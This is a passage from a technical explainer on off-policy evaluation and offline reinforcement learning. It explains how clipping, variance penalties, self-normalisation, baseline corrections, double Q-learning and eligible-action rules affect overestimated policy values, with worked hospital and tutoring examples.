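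That limit can still be far above any true value. With M = 10 and the original rewards, clipping lowers the estimate for the policy that repeats the log from 110 to 11. It lowers the estimate for the policy that always picks the match from 20 to 2, so training still selects the wrong policy.

For a policy fixed in advance, clipping makes the estimate too low on average if no reward is negative, because it can only reduce the terms of the sum. London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, use the same property for a related method that raises very small logging probabilities to a minimum value. If rewards are negative, clipping makes the estimate too high, so bad policies look better. If the cap M is so small that it applies to every weight, all policies receive the same score.

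### The variance penalty

*Counterfactual risk minimization* subtracts a penalty that grows with the variance of a policy's estimate, which is usually highest for policies far from the logging policy. With uᵢ = rᵢ · min(M, wᵢ), training maximises

(1/n) Σ uᵢ − λ √(Var(u)/n)

where Var(u) is the variance of the uᵢ across the records and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Swaminathan and Joachims derive this form from a lower bound on the true value. For rewards between 0 and 1 and at least 16 records, with probability at least 1 − γ,

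V(π) ≥ (1/n) Σ uᵢ − √(18 · Var(u) · Q/n) − 15MQ/(n − 1)

for all policies under consideration at once. Q is the logarithm of 10/γ times a measure of how many different policies the search can choose from. Because the bound holds for every policy simultaneously, it also holds for the one that training selects, which an unbiased estimator alone can't offer.

The bound is loose. With 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 records, M = 10 and a 95 percent guarantee, Q is about 12.2 and the last term alone is 0.18. A hospital could not use this bound to confirm a survival gain of a few percentage points. In practice, researchers take the form of the penalty from the bound and choose λ and M by scoring policies on held-out records.

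In their earlier experiments, Swaminathan and Joachims compared training on this objective, a method they call POEM (Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models), with clipped IS on four datasets in which a policy assigns labels to items. The penalty reduced the number of wrong labels on every dataset, but by very different amounts. On the TMC dataset, with one of two optimisation methods, the average fell from 2.81 wrong labels per item to 2.20. On LYRL, it fell only from 0.921 to 0.918.

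Propensity overfitting can also go unpenalized, because the penalty uses the variance *in the records*. A policy that avoids the log has uᵢ = 0 everywhere, so its variance is zero. The policy that repeats the log can also avoid the penalty. About nine times in ten, none of the ten logged outputs in the example is the match. With the original rewards and no clipping, every uᵢ is then exactly 100, so the variance is zero and the estimate stays at 100. A very large λ makes the problem worse, because a policy that avoids all the data has no penalty.

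London and Sandler instead penalise the squared distance between the new policy's parameters and those of the logging policy. This is simpler to compute than the variance penalty and was competitive with it in their experiments. It limits how far training can move the importance weights, but it also penalises good policies that differ greatly from the logging policy.

### Self-normalisation

In a later paper, Swaminathan and Joachims address the problem directly by training on WIS. Doubling every weight leaves WIS unchanged, so a policy can't improve its score by raising S alone. Adding a constant to every reward also adds exactly that constant to every policy's estimate. Their training method, Norm-POEM, replaces IS with WIS and keeps the clipping and a variance penalty.

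WIS can still overstate a policy's value, but its estimate cannot exceed the best recorded reward. The policy that passed the mean-weight check in the example has a WIS estimate of 2 and a true value of about 1. Training can produce such overestimates by concentrating the weight on a few records with good outcomes, or by steering the policy away from the treatments given to patients who did badly. Some methods prevent this avoidance by restricting which actions the policy can choose.

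To test whether the fault matters in practice, Swaminathan and Joachims needed data for which they knew the true value of every policy. They started from the same four datasets, in which each item comes with its correct labels. TMC has 22 possible labels, and so about four million possible combinations of them. They trained a simple classifier on 5 percent of the training items and used it as the logging policy. It labelled each training item four times, sampling at random from its own probabilities. They trained the new policies using only the number of wrong labels each time, without information about which ones were wrong. They then scored these policies on separate items using the correct labels, so the final score involved no importance weights.

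They ran each method twice, once with the losses shifted to make all rewards zero or negative and once to make them zero or positive. The table gives averages over ten runs. In each cell, the first number is the mean weight before clipping and the second is the number of wrong labels per test item.

| Method | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1 / 1.51 | 1 / 5.58 | 1 / 3.44 | 1 / 1.46 |
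| POEM, negative rewards | 0.274 / 2.06 | 0.028 / 5.44 | 0.000 / 17.3 | 0.175 / 2.40 |
| POEM, positive rewards | 1.782 / 1.20 | 5.352 / 4.52 | 2.802 / 2.15 | 1.230 / 0.91 |
| Norm-POEM, negative rewards | 0.981 / 1.06 | 0.840 / 3.88 | 0.941 / 2.08 | 0.945 / 0.80 |
| Norm-POEM, positive rewards | 0.981 / 1.05 | 0.821 / 3.88 | 0.938 / 2.07 | 0.945 / 0.80 |

POEM with negative rewards learned to avoid the logged outputs, just as in the k-output example. On TMC, its mean importance weight was 0.000 and it got 17.3 of 22 labels wrong, whereas tossing a coin for each label would get 11 wrong on average. This run differed from the one with 2.15 wrong labels only by a constant added to the losses. Norm-POEM's results hardly changed between the two versions of the losses.

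With positive rewards, POEM still learned a good policy on TMC, nearly as good as Norm-POEM's. But its mean weight was 2.8, so its plain IS estimate on the training records would be about 2.8 times its WIS estimate. The training score would therefore have worked fairly well for choosing a policy, but would have been badly wrong as a published estimate of the policy's performance. On Yeast, where the mean weight was 5.35, the chosen policy was also clearly worse than Norm-POEM's.

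The trained parameters suggest the same mechanism. With positive rewards, POEM's parameters became very large as training pushed the probability of every logged output toward 1, while Norm-POEM's stayed much smaller.

Self-normalisation was not enough without the variance penalty on one of the four datasets, TMC. When Swaminathan and Joachims removed the penalty from Norm-POEM, the number of wrong labels on TMC rose from 2.07 to 3.61, slightly more than under the logging policy. The penalty made little difference on the other three datasets. All these tests involve a single decision per item and exactly known logging probabilities, which makes them easier than hospital data.

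### Additive corrections

Another way to use the fact that S should equal 1 is to subtract something when it is too high. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, study the estimate

β + (1/n) Σ wᵢ (rᵢ − β) = IS + β(1 − S)

where the constant β is called a *baseline*. For a fixed policy and a fixed β, the correction averages zero, so the estimate remains unbiased. Statisticians call a quantity with a known average that reduces variance in this way a *control variate*. Here the control variate is additive, whereas WIS uses S as a multiplicative one by dividing by it.

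How do the two compare for scoring a policy? Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that with enough records and the best choice of β, the additive estimate has a mean squared error no higher than that of WIS, and usually a lower one. With many records, WIS behaves like the additive estimate with β equal to the policy's true value V. The value that minimises the variance is

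β* = Cov(w, wr) / Var(w)

and this usually differs from V.

WIS can have almost as low a variance as the additive estimate with the best baseline, β*. Suppose treatment A saves 50 percent of patients and B saves 90 percent, and the new policy again swaps the doctors' probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The policy's true value is 0.82, and β* is about 0.93. For large n, the variance of IS is about 2.23/n. Dividing by S, as WIS does, reduces it to about 0.33/n, and the additive estimate with β* has a variance of about 0.30/n.

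Jeunen and Gupta's theorem applies only to evaluation. They prove it for a fixed policy, whose weights are independent across records and average 1. Neither condition need hold for a policy trained on those same records. They also note that estimating β* from the same data reintroduces a small bias, of the same order as the bias of WIS. Analysts can remove this bias by estimating β* on separate records. With very few records, Jeunen and Gupta still consider WIS a stable default.

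In their 2024 paper, Gupta and colleagues show that training on WIS is equivalent to training on IS with a suitable constant subtracted from every reward. BanditNet, a 2018 method by Joachims and colleagues, already used this equivalence to train on small batches of records, as is usual, which WIS does not allow directly because it is a ratio of two sums. BanditNet finds the constant by trial and error, whereas Gupta and colleagues calculate the one that minimises the variance of the training steps. In their simulations of a recommender system, training on small batches with this constant gave better policies than BanditNet. When every step used all the records, a constant chosen to minimise the variance of the estimate reached about the same result as WIS, but faster.

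The additive estimate is still not safe to report after training, because with a β fixed in advance it can fall outside the range of the rewards. In the log from the table, β = 1 gives an estimate of 11 both for the policy that always picks the match and for the one that repeats the log. With β = 1.5, the matching policy correctly scores higher, but its estimate is 6.5 when its true value is 2.

### Flexible models and the recorded action

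Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) explain in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* why a constant between the two rewards ranks the right policy first, and why such a constant rarely exists outside simple examples. They study models with so many parameters that training can reach the best possible score on every record separately, as it often can with large neural networks.

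Suppose a patient's reward is a health score, always above zero, that would be 0.6 under treatment A and 0.7 under B. If the doctors gave A, the patient adds 0.6 · π(A)/π₀(A) to the IS sum, and training raises this term by setting π(A) to 1. If they gave B, training sets π(B) to 1. The trained policy copies whichever treatment was recorded, even though B is better for this patient in both cases.

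A *value-based* method instead fits a function q̂(s, a) to the recorded rewards and chooses the action with the highest prediction. For this patient, predicting 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B has zero error whichever treatment the doctors gave. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call an objective *action-stable* if the same prediction is optimal whichever action the log contains. Value-based objectives always have this property. A *policy-based* objective, which scores the policy directly through weighted rewards, has it only if exactly one action has a reward above the baseline. Finding a baseline that separates the best action from the rest in every situation is generally as hard as learning the value function.

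The instability costs true value as well as inflating the estimate. With two actions, each having a logging probability of at least τ, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the average loss on the recorded situations is at least

τ · E[p(s) · Δ(s)]

where p(s) is the probability that the objective is unstable in situation s and Δ(s) is the difference in expected reward between the two actions. If the doctors toss a coin between A and B for patients like the one above, the loss is at least 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The doctors' coin toss loses exactly as much, so training has gained nothing on these patients.

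The simplest flexible model treats each new patient like the most similar recorded one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct problems where this model does no better on new patients than on the recorded ones, even with unlimited data and no noise in the rewards. They conjecture that similar results hold for neural networks. For value-based methods, they prove that the loss is at most 2/√τ times the root mean squared error of q̂, so a model that predicts rewards well also yields a good policy.

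Their experiments with neural networks support the conjecture. In one, they kept 100 situations and all the possible rewards fixed, redrew the logged actions 20 times, and trained a policy with each method on every draw. The policy-based method produced very different policies from one draw to the next, while the value-based method produced nearly the same policy every time.

In another experiment, the actions were the ten possible labels for images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. Adding 0.1 to these rewards gave wrong labels a slightly positive reward and made the objective unstable, while subtracting 0.1 made it stable. The unstable version lost much more value than the stable one when the data included only one action per image. The value-based method did best when the logging policy was uniform, and the stable policy-based version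 matched it under another logging policy.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues distinguish this fault from the high variance of importance weights. When a model can fit every record separately, the size of a positive weight doesn't affect which action training chooses for that record. More uniform logging reduces the variance, but it can make the fault more harmful because it records bad actions more often. Copying the log can help if the logging policy is nearly optimal and the rewards are very noisy, since the recorded actions may then carry more information than the outcomes.

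Brandfonbrener and colleagues warn that policy-based training may do better than value-based training if there are unrecorded causes, if some actions had no chance of appearing in the log, or if the model is too simple to represent the true value function. The doubly robust (DR) estimator doesn't combine the strengths of both methods when the value model q̂ is flexible enough to reproduce every recorded reward exactly. Unless q̂ was fitted to separate records, the prediction errors that DR is supposed to reweight are then all zero, and DR reduces to the value-based estimate, including whatever errors q̂ makes about actions the records don't show.

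## How a policy exploits a learned value function or simulator

A value-based method chooses the action with the highest predicted value, so it tends to choose actions that the learned function q̂ overrates. This can inflate its estimate even though it uses no importance weights. If each patient needs several decisions, q̂ is also trained on its own predictions, so errors about late decisions spread to earlier ones.

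### The maximum in Q-learning

*Q-learning* estimates the total future reward of each action, assuming that the best available action follows at every later step. After action a in situation s has brought reward r and led to situation s′, the method makes the update

q̂(s, a) ← q̂(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ q̂(s′, a′) − q̂(s, a) ]

The bracket contains the new target minus the old prediction, and the learning rate α sets how far the prediction moves towards the target. Many methods for learning from fixed records use variants of this rule, as Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*.

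Taking the maximum over actions makes the target too high on average, even if every prediction is unbiased. This *maximisation bias* has the same cause as the optimizer's curse. If ten actions are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.065, the average excess is 1.54 × 0.065, or 0.1.

A researcher who picks one policy from a list makes this error once. Q-learning makes it at every step, because each maximum becomes part of the target for the step before. Learning a prediction from other predictions in this way is called *bootstrapping*. Suppose every maximum adds 0.1 and the discount γ is 0.99. If the predictions for the next step are already too high by E, the new target is too high by 0.99 × (E + 0.1). The error stops growing when

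E = 0.99 × (E + 0.1), which gives E = 0.099 / 0.01 = 9.9

If each round of learning replaces all predictions with their targets, the error is 0.1 after one round, 0.9 after ten and 6.3 after a hundred. With a discount of 0.9, the error would level off at 0.9, so its size depends heavily on how far ahead the method looks.

The overestimate is usually larger in situations with more actions to choose from or fewer records of each action. Actions that lead to these situations then look better than they are, so training steers the policy towards situations where the value estimates are least reliable.

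### Two sets of values

In 2010 Hado van Hasselt proposed *double Q-learning*, which keeps two sets of values, q̂₁ and q̂₂, learned from different experience. For each update, a coin toss decides which set to change. If it is the first, the update is

q̂₁(s, a) ← q̂₁(s, a) + α [ r + γ q̂₂(s′, a*) − q̂₁(s, a) ]

where a* is the action with the highest value under q̂₁ in situation s′. The first set picks the action and the second set scores it. A lucky error in q̂₁ can still decide which action wins, but it doesn't enter the score.

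Suppose two treatments save 70 and 75 percent of patients, and each set of values contains estimates of both rates, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. The treatment with the higher estimate in the first set is the better one 76 percent of the time.

| Average, in percent | Treatments save 70 and 70 | Treatments save 70 and 75 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the best treatment | 70.0 | 75.0 |
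| Highest estimate in one set | 72.8 | 76.0 |
| Double estimate | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| True value of the chosen treatment | 70.0 | 73.8 |

In the second case, the double estimate is 1.2 points too low for the *best* treatment, because the first set sometimes picks the worse one. Q-learning's targets require the best action's value, so this shortfall can build up through bootstrapping, just as the excess did. But the double estimate is exactly right, on average, for the treatment that was *chosen*. Reporting how well a trained policy will do requires the value of what was chosen, so the shortfall doesn't matter there.

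Choosing an action with one set of value estimates and scoring it with another relies on the two sets having independent errors. A 2016 version for neural networks, by van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, scores the action with an older copy of the same network. This takes little extra compute, but the two networks' errors are only partly independent. If both sets are learned from the same fixed records, they lack information about the same actions.

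### Actions missing from the records

A neural network estimates a value for every action, including those that never appear in the data, whereas a table would leave those at their starting values. Gulcehre and colleagues give an example with three actions, only one of which is in the data. The network fits that action well and extrapolates to the other two. If its estimate for one of them is too high, the maximum selects that action, and the data contain no outcome that would correct the error.

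A program that can act in the world as it learns tends to correct its overestimates. It tries the overrated action, gets a lower reward than it predicted and lowers the value. Gulcehre and colleagues note that overestimation can even be useful there, because it encourages exploration. A program that learns only from fixed records can't try the action, so it never gets the reward that would correct its estimate.

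The error can also grow with each round of training. Suppose the network has a single adjustable number θ. It predicts θ for a recorded action and 2θ for an unrecorded action in the situation that follows. The reward is always zero, so both true values are zero. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the target for the recorded action is 0.99 × 2θ. Fitting that target nearly doubles θ, which also nearly doubles the prediction for the unrecorded action and raises the next target. If θ starts at 0.01, it is about 9 after ten rounds and about 8,600 after twenty. Gulcehre and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient training of a neural network can diverge through this kind of feedback loop.

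Recent work still starts from this problem. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) begins with the point that a fixed dataset can't cover every combination of situation and action, and that training collects no new observations that would correct a bad guess. It proposes a form of pessimism that uses a lower bound on q̂ to choose the actions that enter the targets.

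### Errors that act as rewards

*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons why learning from fixed records overestimates value. First, any policy far from the logging policy is hard to evaluate, even with fresh data. Second, *iterative error exploitation* arises when a program alternates between improving a policy against the value estimate q̂ and refitting q̂ to the same records.

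Their argument starts from the equation that a fitted value function satisfies up to some error ε:

q̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[q̂(s′, a′)] + ε(s, a)

The true value function satisfies the same equation without ε. Subtracting one from the other and substituting repeatedly for the later steps gives

q̂(s, a) − q(s, a) = E[ε(s₀, a₀) + γ ε(s₁, a₁) + γ² ε(s₂, a₂) + …]

where the average runs over the situations and actions that follow from s and a under the new policy. The right-hand side has exactly the form of a value function, with ε in place of the reward. A program that maximises q̂ is therefore maximising the total of r + ε, and it treats a place where the fit errs upwards like a place that pays.

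The argument assumes that ε stays the same while the policy changes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider this a reasonable simplification, since the errors depend mainly on the records and programs usually start each new fit from the previous one. The errors tend to be largest where records are scarce. The first improvement step uses q̂ for the logging policy, whose actions the records cover well, so the accumulated error is small. Each further step can move the policy to where the errors are larger, until they outweigh the real differences in reward.

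The paper illustrates this in a small grid with one good state, which always pays 1, and many bad states, whose rewards are normally distributed with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. A bad state that appears only once in the records has a 6.7 percent chance of looking better than the good one. With four visits, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. Among a hundred bad states seen once each, about seven would look better than the good one, and these errors persist because the program reuses the same records at every step. In the run the paper shows, the policy after one improvement step was better than any later one.

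The same thing happened on standard benchmarks with simulated robots. The table compares one improvement step with repeated improvement, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The scores come from running the trained policies, so errors in q̂ do not bias them.

| Robot and logging policy | One step | Several full steps | Continuous alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
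| HalfCheetah, partly trained | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Hopper, partly trained | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

Random data reverse the result for HalfCheetah. A random policy tries a wide range of actions, which leaves fewer large errors to exploit, and it is so poor that one step of improvement isn't enough to make it good. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore recommend the one-step method as a first thing to try, not as a general solution. Gulcehre and colleagues reached a similar design working mainly on Atari games rather than robots. Their method takes no maximum over actions while learning the logging policy's value function, and applies the maximum only once, when the policy is deployed.

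### Scoring the policy with a separate value function

If the overestimation comes from training the policy against q̂, a value function not used in the training should not share it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this on the HalfCheetah data from the partly trained policy. At each training checkpoint, they ran the current policy three times from each of 1,000 recorded pairs of situation and action to estimate the pair's true value, then compared the result with the predictions of two value functions. The q̂ used in training overestimated, but a second function, fitted from scratch to separately collected records from the same logging policy, did not show the same upward bias.

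The second function was still inaccurate. Its squared error tended to grow as the policy moved away from the logging policy, so it could be badly wrong about a particular policy without being consistently too high or too low. The paper presents the errors as histograms, which show the direction of the bias more clearly than its size. The 1,000 pairs also came from the records, so unrecorded actions affect their values only through later steps, and the test doesn't cover the values of the actions the trained policy would choose first.

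Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had already compared training estimates with true values on a much larger scale. For each of their simulated control tasks they trained 256 policies with three algorithms, and ran every policy for 100 episodes to find its actual value. All three algorithms fit the value function with the same rule, so differences in overestimation point to how each one trains its policy:

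- Behaviour cloning (BC) imitates the recorded actions and ignores q̂.
- Critic regularised regression (CRR) also imitates recorded actions, but gives more weight to those with high predicted values.
- D4PG, a method originally designed for learning by interaction, adjusts the policy in whatever direction raises q̂, with nothing to hold it near the recorded actions.

Nearly all the training estimates were too high. The more an algorithm relied on q̂ to choose actions, the larger the excess, so it was largest for D4PG, smaller for CRR and smallest for BC. In the hardest tasks, which involve steering a simulated human body from camera images, the training estimates made D4PG look like the best algorithm when it was the worst.

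Paine and colleagues then froze each policy and fitted a new value function to it with fitted Q evaluation (FQE). This greatly reduced the overestimation for all three algorithms. For BC and CRR, the rank correlation between the new estimates and the actual values was above 0.9 on most tasks, high enough to choose a policy close to the best. But D4PG's estimates on the human-body tasks were still far too high, and its policies remained hard to rank.

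The new functions were fitted to the same records used to train the policies, unlike the second function in the HalfCheetah test. Freezing the policy stops q̂ and the policy from adapting to each other's errors, which would explain why refitting helped so much. But refitting can't supply outcomes for actions missing from the records, and D4PG is the algorithm most free to choose such actions.

A more recent comparison finds that training data still give a misleading picture of a policy's performance. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) studied proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that collects new data with each version of the policy. They made 30 training runs on each of seven simulated control tasks and compared two criteria for choosing which version to keep. One used the average reward over the latest 50 training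 episodes. The other used five extra episodes, run by the current version from fixed starting positions not used in training. They measured each version's actual performance from 500 further starting positions.

The two criteria sometimes led to policies of different quality. In those cases, choosing by the extra episodes gave the better one 75 percent of the time when the latest version had lost little of the run's earlier performance, and 92 percent of the time when it had lost most of it. Five fresh episodes were usually a better guide than fifty reused ones. The training estimates often kept rising smoothly while actual performance fell, or dropped only late and slightly.

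Reuse of the data is only one possible cause. The latest 50 training episodes may come from several versions of the policy, so their average lags behind a sudden fall. Training episodes also include random exploration, which the extra episodes leave out. Echevarrieta and colleagues name both causes along with overfitting, but their experiment doesn't separate the three. With PPO, researchers can run the extra episodes using about a fifth as much interaction as the training itself, but a hospital with only old records can't generate them, however much computing it uses.

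### Policies trained in a simulator

Researchers can also use old records to build a simulator. The program learns to predict the next situation and the reward for any action, then tries out policies in the learned model. Researchers can simulate a million patients, which makes the standard error of the policy's average reward tiny. But that average estimates the policy's value in the simulator, which may be far from its value in the hospital.

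Suppose a course of treatment has ten stages with ten possible drugs at each, and every drug gets the patient safely through its stage with probability 0.9. Every policy therefore saves 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, of patients. Researchers build a simulator by estimating each of the hundred probabilities from 50 records. The highest of the ten estimates at each stage averages 0.96, and a policy trained in the simulator always picks that drug. Its simulated survival rate averages 66 percent, nearly double the true rate. If the researchers fitted a second simulator to 50 new records for each drug, the same policy's simulated survival rate would average 35 percent.

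New records help here because the simulator has the right structure and only its parameter values are wrong. Often the structure is also wrong, and a policy can then exploit a mistake that every simulator of the same design would repeat. Paine and colleagues give this as the main objection to scoring policies in a learned model, since the model may fail to capture how the world changes, especially when it has to predict camera images.

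### Student models and the robust evaluation matrix

In tutoring software, for example, a policy decides which exercise or explanation a student sees next. Testing a new policy on real students takes time and may harm their learning, so researchers fit a *student model*, which predicts how each activity changes what a student knows, and use it as a simulator. Many of these models assume that students never forget what they have learned.

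A lesson has time for 20 practice turns, and a test follows a week later. One policy has students practise 20 words once each, and another has them practise 10 words twice each. In the first student model, each turn teaches an unlearned word permanently with probability 0.6. The second model makes the same predictions for the lesson, but students then forget two thirds of the learned words they practised once and one sixth of those they practised twice.

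| Student model used as simulator | 20 words once | 10 words twice |
|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 12.0 words known at the test | 8.4 |
| Forgetting | 4.0 | 7.0 |

A policy trained in the first model has students practise every word once, and that model predicts they will know 12 words. If the second model is right, they will know 4, and the rejected policy would have taught them 7. Records of answers during the lesson can't show which model is right, however many there are, because both models fit them equally well.

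*Robust Evaluation Matrix* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2017) proposed a table of this kind as a general check, because existing simulations could overestimate how well new ways of teaching would work. Researchers derive a policy from one student model, then simulate it and competing policies in several others. If the new policy performs best in all of them, there is a good case for trying it on students. If it performs best only in the model that produced it, as in the example, the predicted gain probably comes from that model's assumptions.

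Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill applied the matrix to a tutoring system for fractions and to a concept-learning task from earlier research. The two cases illustrate its two uses, which are detecting that a new policy may not help actual students and finding one that may. The check depends on the range of models included. If none of them included forgetting, practising every word once could score best under all of them. The matrix also doesn't produce a corrected estimate. In the example, it gives 12 and 4 for the same policy, with no way to tell which is closer to the true value.

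A student model can also affect an evaluation that doesn't simulate lessons. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) scores teaching policies from records, but describes each student by an ability estimate from the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. The paper finds that the model's calibration directly affects the evaluation's reliability, and recommends reporting calibration with any such result. Its ability estimates also use each student's complete record, including answers given after the decision under evaluation. A program teaching a new student would have to start with much rougher estimates.

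A trial on students avoids these problems because it measures what they do. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) reports trials of trained policies that choose which help to give students in an online tutoring system. In a high school biology course, students reached their target in 71.2 percent of practice sessions under the trained policies, compared with 67.6 percent under policies that chose help at random. Across six science courses, the gains over random help ranged from 1.1 to 4.3 percentage points. The trials don't show how the trained policies compare with a good teacher's choices. The project's earlier offline estimates were for single requests for help, while the trials measured whole sessions, so the difference between the two sets of figures doesn't show whether or by how much the offline estimates were inflated.

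## Why held-out data scored the same way can repeat the error

The usual precaution against an inflated training score is to score the finished policy on a *held-out set*, data kept out of training and used only for scoring. In the earlier notation, the trained policy π* then gets the score

V(π*) + b(π*) + e_new(π*)

As in the example of the 1,000 policies, the new sampling error e_new averages zero, but the estimator bias b(π*) remains if researchers score the held-out data with the same method.

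### A policy that leaves the sickest patients untreated

Suppose a held-out set contains 50 healthy patients and 50 sick ones. Each healthy patient has a reward of 1 and a weight of 1 under every policy. A sick patient has a reward of 0 if treated and −1 if untreated, and doctors leave sick patients untreated only 1 percent of the time. Training has produced a policy that withholds treatment from every sick patient. Its true value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, while a policy that treats every sick patient has a value of 0.5.

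Under the withholding policy, each treated sick patient has a weight of 0 and each untreated one has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. If the held-out set contains k untreated sick patients,

WIS = (50 − 100k) / (50 + 100k) and IS = (50 − 100k) / 100

| Untreated sick patients, k | Chance | WIS | IS | Mean weight | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 30.6% | −0.33 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
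| 2 | 7.6% | −0.60 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | −0.71 or lower | −2.5 or lower | 3.5 or higher | 4.1 or higher |

In 60.5 percent of held-out sets, WIS gives the withholding policy a score of 1.0, as if every patient were healthy. The policy that treats everyone scores about 0.5. The withholding policy's true value is 0, so its average WIS score of about 0.45 over all possible held-out sets is entirely estimator bias. If training used 100 other patients, the policy was selected because none of the sick ones went untreated, which gave it a training score of 1.0. Fresh data therefore remove a little over half of the inflation on average.

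With 1,000 held-out patients, the average WIS score would fall to about 0.05. But more records help only if they include enough patients who were treated as the policy would treat them. A policy that makes many decisions per patient can easily choose a sequence of treatments that even a large hospital has never recorded.

Plain IS has no bias here, and its scores for the withholding policy average 0. Yet in the same 60.5 percent of held-out sets, it gives that policy a score of 0.5, equal to that of the policy that treats everyone. The average is correct only because the other sets give large negative scores, and researchers normally have just one set.

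The effective sample size (ESS) is 50 when the score is wrong, but drops to 2.2 as soon as the harm shows up through one untreated patient. So a hospital that rejected any score with an ESS below 10 would discard every negative score and accept only the false 1.0.

The mean weight of 0.5 is a warning sign, because the weights should average 1, but it is a weak one, because the mean has a standard error of 0.7 in this example. Calculating the mean separately for each group is more informative. It is 1 among the healthy patients and 0 among the sick ones, so the set contains no evidence about how the policy would affect the sick ones.

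*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) describes the same danger in real sepsis data. A policy that never treated critical patients would get a misleadingly high off-policy score. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from such patients, so the weights of those who died would tend towards zero, which would remove most of the negative rewards. Nanayakkara and colleagues put their own off-policy estimates in a supplement and did not claim that their trained policy would do better than doctors.

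### Weights that shift between patients

A policy can choose treatments, but it can't choose which patients arrive. Importance weights can nevertheless change the mix of patients in the estimate, as Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, show by splitting it into three sums. For a single decision, let p(x) be the share of patients with starting condition x, W(x) their share of the total weight, v(x) the policy's true value for them, and r̄(x) the weighted average of their recorded rewards. Then

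WIS = Σ p(x) v(x) + Σ [W(x) − p(x)] v(x) + Σ W(x) [r̄(x) − v(x)]

The sum Σ p(x) v(x) is the policy's true value for the recorded mix of patients. The middle sum is the error from moving weight between starting conditions, and the last sum is the error in the rewards within each condition. In the example with no untreated sick patient, the middle sum is (1 − 0.5) × 1 + (0 − 0.5) × (−1) = 1 and the other two are zero, so the whole score comes from replacing the sick patients with healthy ones.

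Liu and colleagues argue that a validation set generally can't correct this, because a policy that avoids the treatments recorded for the sickest patients in one set will probably do the same in the other. They warn that the policy may need to do this for only a few patients, which hardly changes the variance or the ESS. Suppose 5 percent of patients survive 20 percent of the time whatever the treatment, and the rest survive 75 percent of the time. A policy could copy the doctors for most patients but choose a treatment for that 5 percent that none of them received. WIS would then show a false gain of 2.75 percentage points, with an ESS equal to 95 percent of the number of patients.

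A policy can avoid recorded failures more easily when it makes several decisions in a row. One of the paper's examples is like a risky operation that succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to further procedures, all of which end badly. If those procedures involve ten yes-or-no decisions, there are 1,024 possible sequences. A policy can recommend the operation followed by a sequence that nobody in the training data received, so that all the recorded failures have a weight of zero. If the operation failed for 250 held-out patients and their doctors made the later decisions at random, there is a 78 percent chance that none of them received that sequence either. The held-out WIS score would then also count only the successes.

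Making all rewards non-negative stops avoidance from inflating the IS estimate, but not the WIS estimate. If we add 1 to every reward in the 100-patient example, the IS estimate for the withholding policy is 1.0 when no untreated patient appears, which is now the policy's true value. The WIS estimate rises to 2.0, which is still 1 too high. Doubly robust (DR) estimates can also be too high, according to Liu and colleagues, because an imperfect value function leaves prediction errors, and a policy can gain by avoiding the negative ones.

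### The eligible-actions rule

Liu and colleagues propose a method, POELA (Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions), that restricts the policy during training. An action is *eligible* for a patient only if the records contain a patient who received that action and whose recorded measurements are within a distance δ of this patient's. After every training step, POELA sets the probability of ineligible actions to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

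This rule solves the 100-patient example if δ separates the sick from the healthy. If the training set contains no untreated sick patient, withholding treatment isn't eligible, and if it contains one, the training score for withholding is already negative. A rule based on the doctors' probabilities could fail because a probability of 1 percent might pass the threshold even when the training set contains no such case.

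For a single decision, Liu and colleagues prove that the weights of the recorded patients within distance δ of any recorded patient add up to at least

1 − δL|A|

where |A| is the number of actions and L limits how fast the policy's probabilities can change between similar patients. The policy therefore can't remove a whole neighbourhood from the estimate. But with 25 actions, the bound is positive only if δL is below 0.04, which means that the probability of each action can barely change within the neighbourhood. For longer stays, a patient's weight also depends on every other step, so the bound for one step doesn't guarantee a positive weight for the whole stay.

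Liu and colleagues tested POELA on a simulator of slow-growing brain tumours, where they could find any policy's true value by running it. Each month for 30 months, a policy gives either a full dose of chemotherapy or none. The reward combines tumour shrinkage with a penalty for the drug. The logging policy followed a nine-month course 70 percent of the time and otherwise acted at random. The training and validation sets each held 1,000 simulated patients, and the test was repeated five times with new data. In the table, 0 is the value of a random policy and 100 is the value of the best policy trained by direct interaction with the simulator. The ranges are standard errors.

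| Training method | True value | Validation WIS minus true value |
|---|---|---|
| POELA | 95.9 ± 1.7 | −1.3 ± 1.9 |
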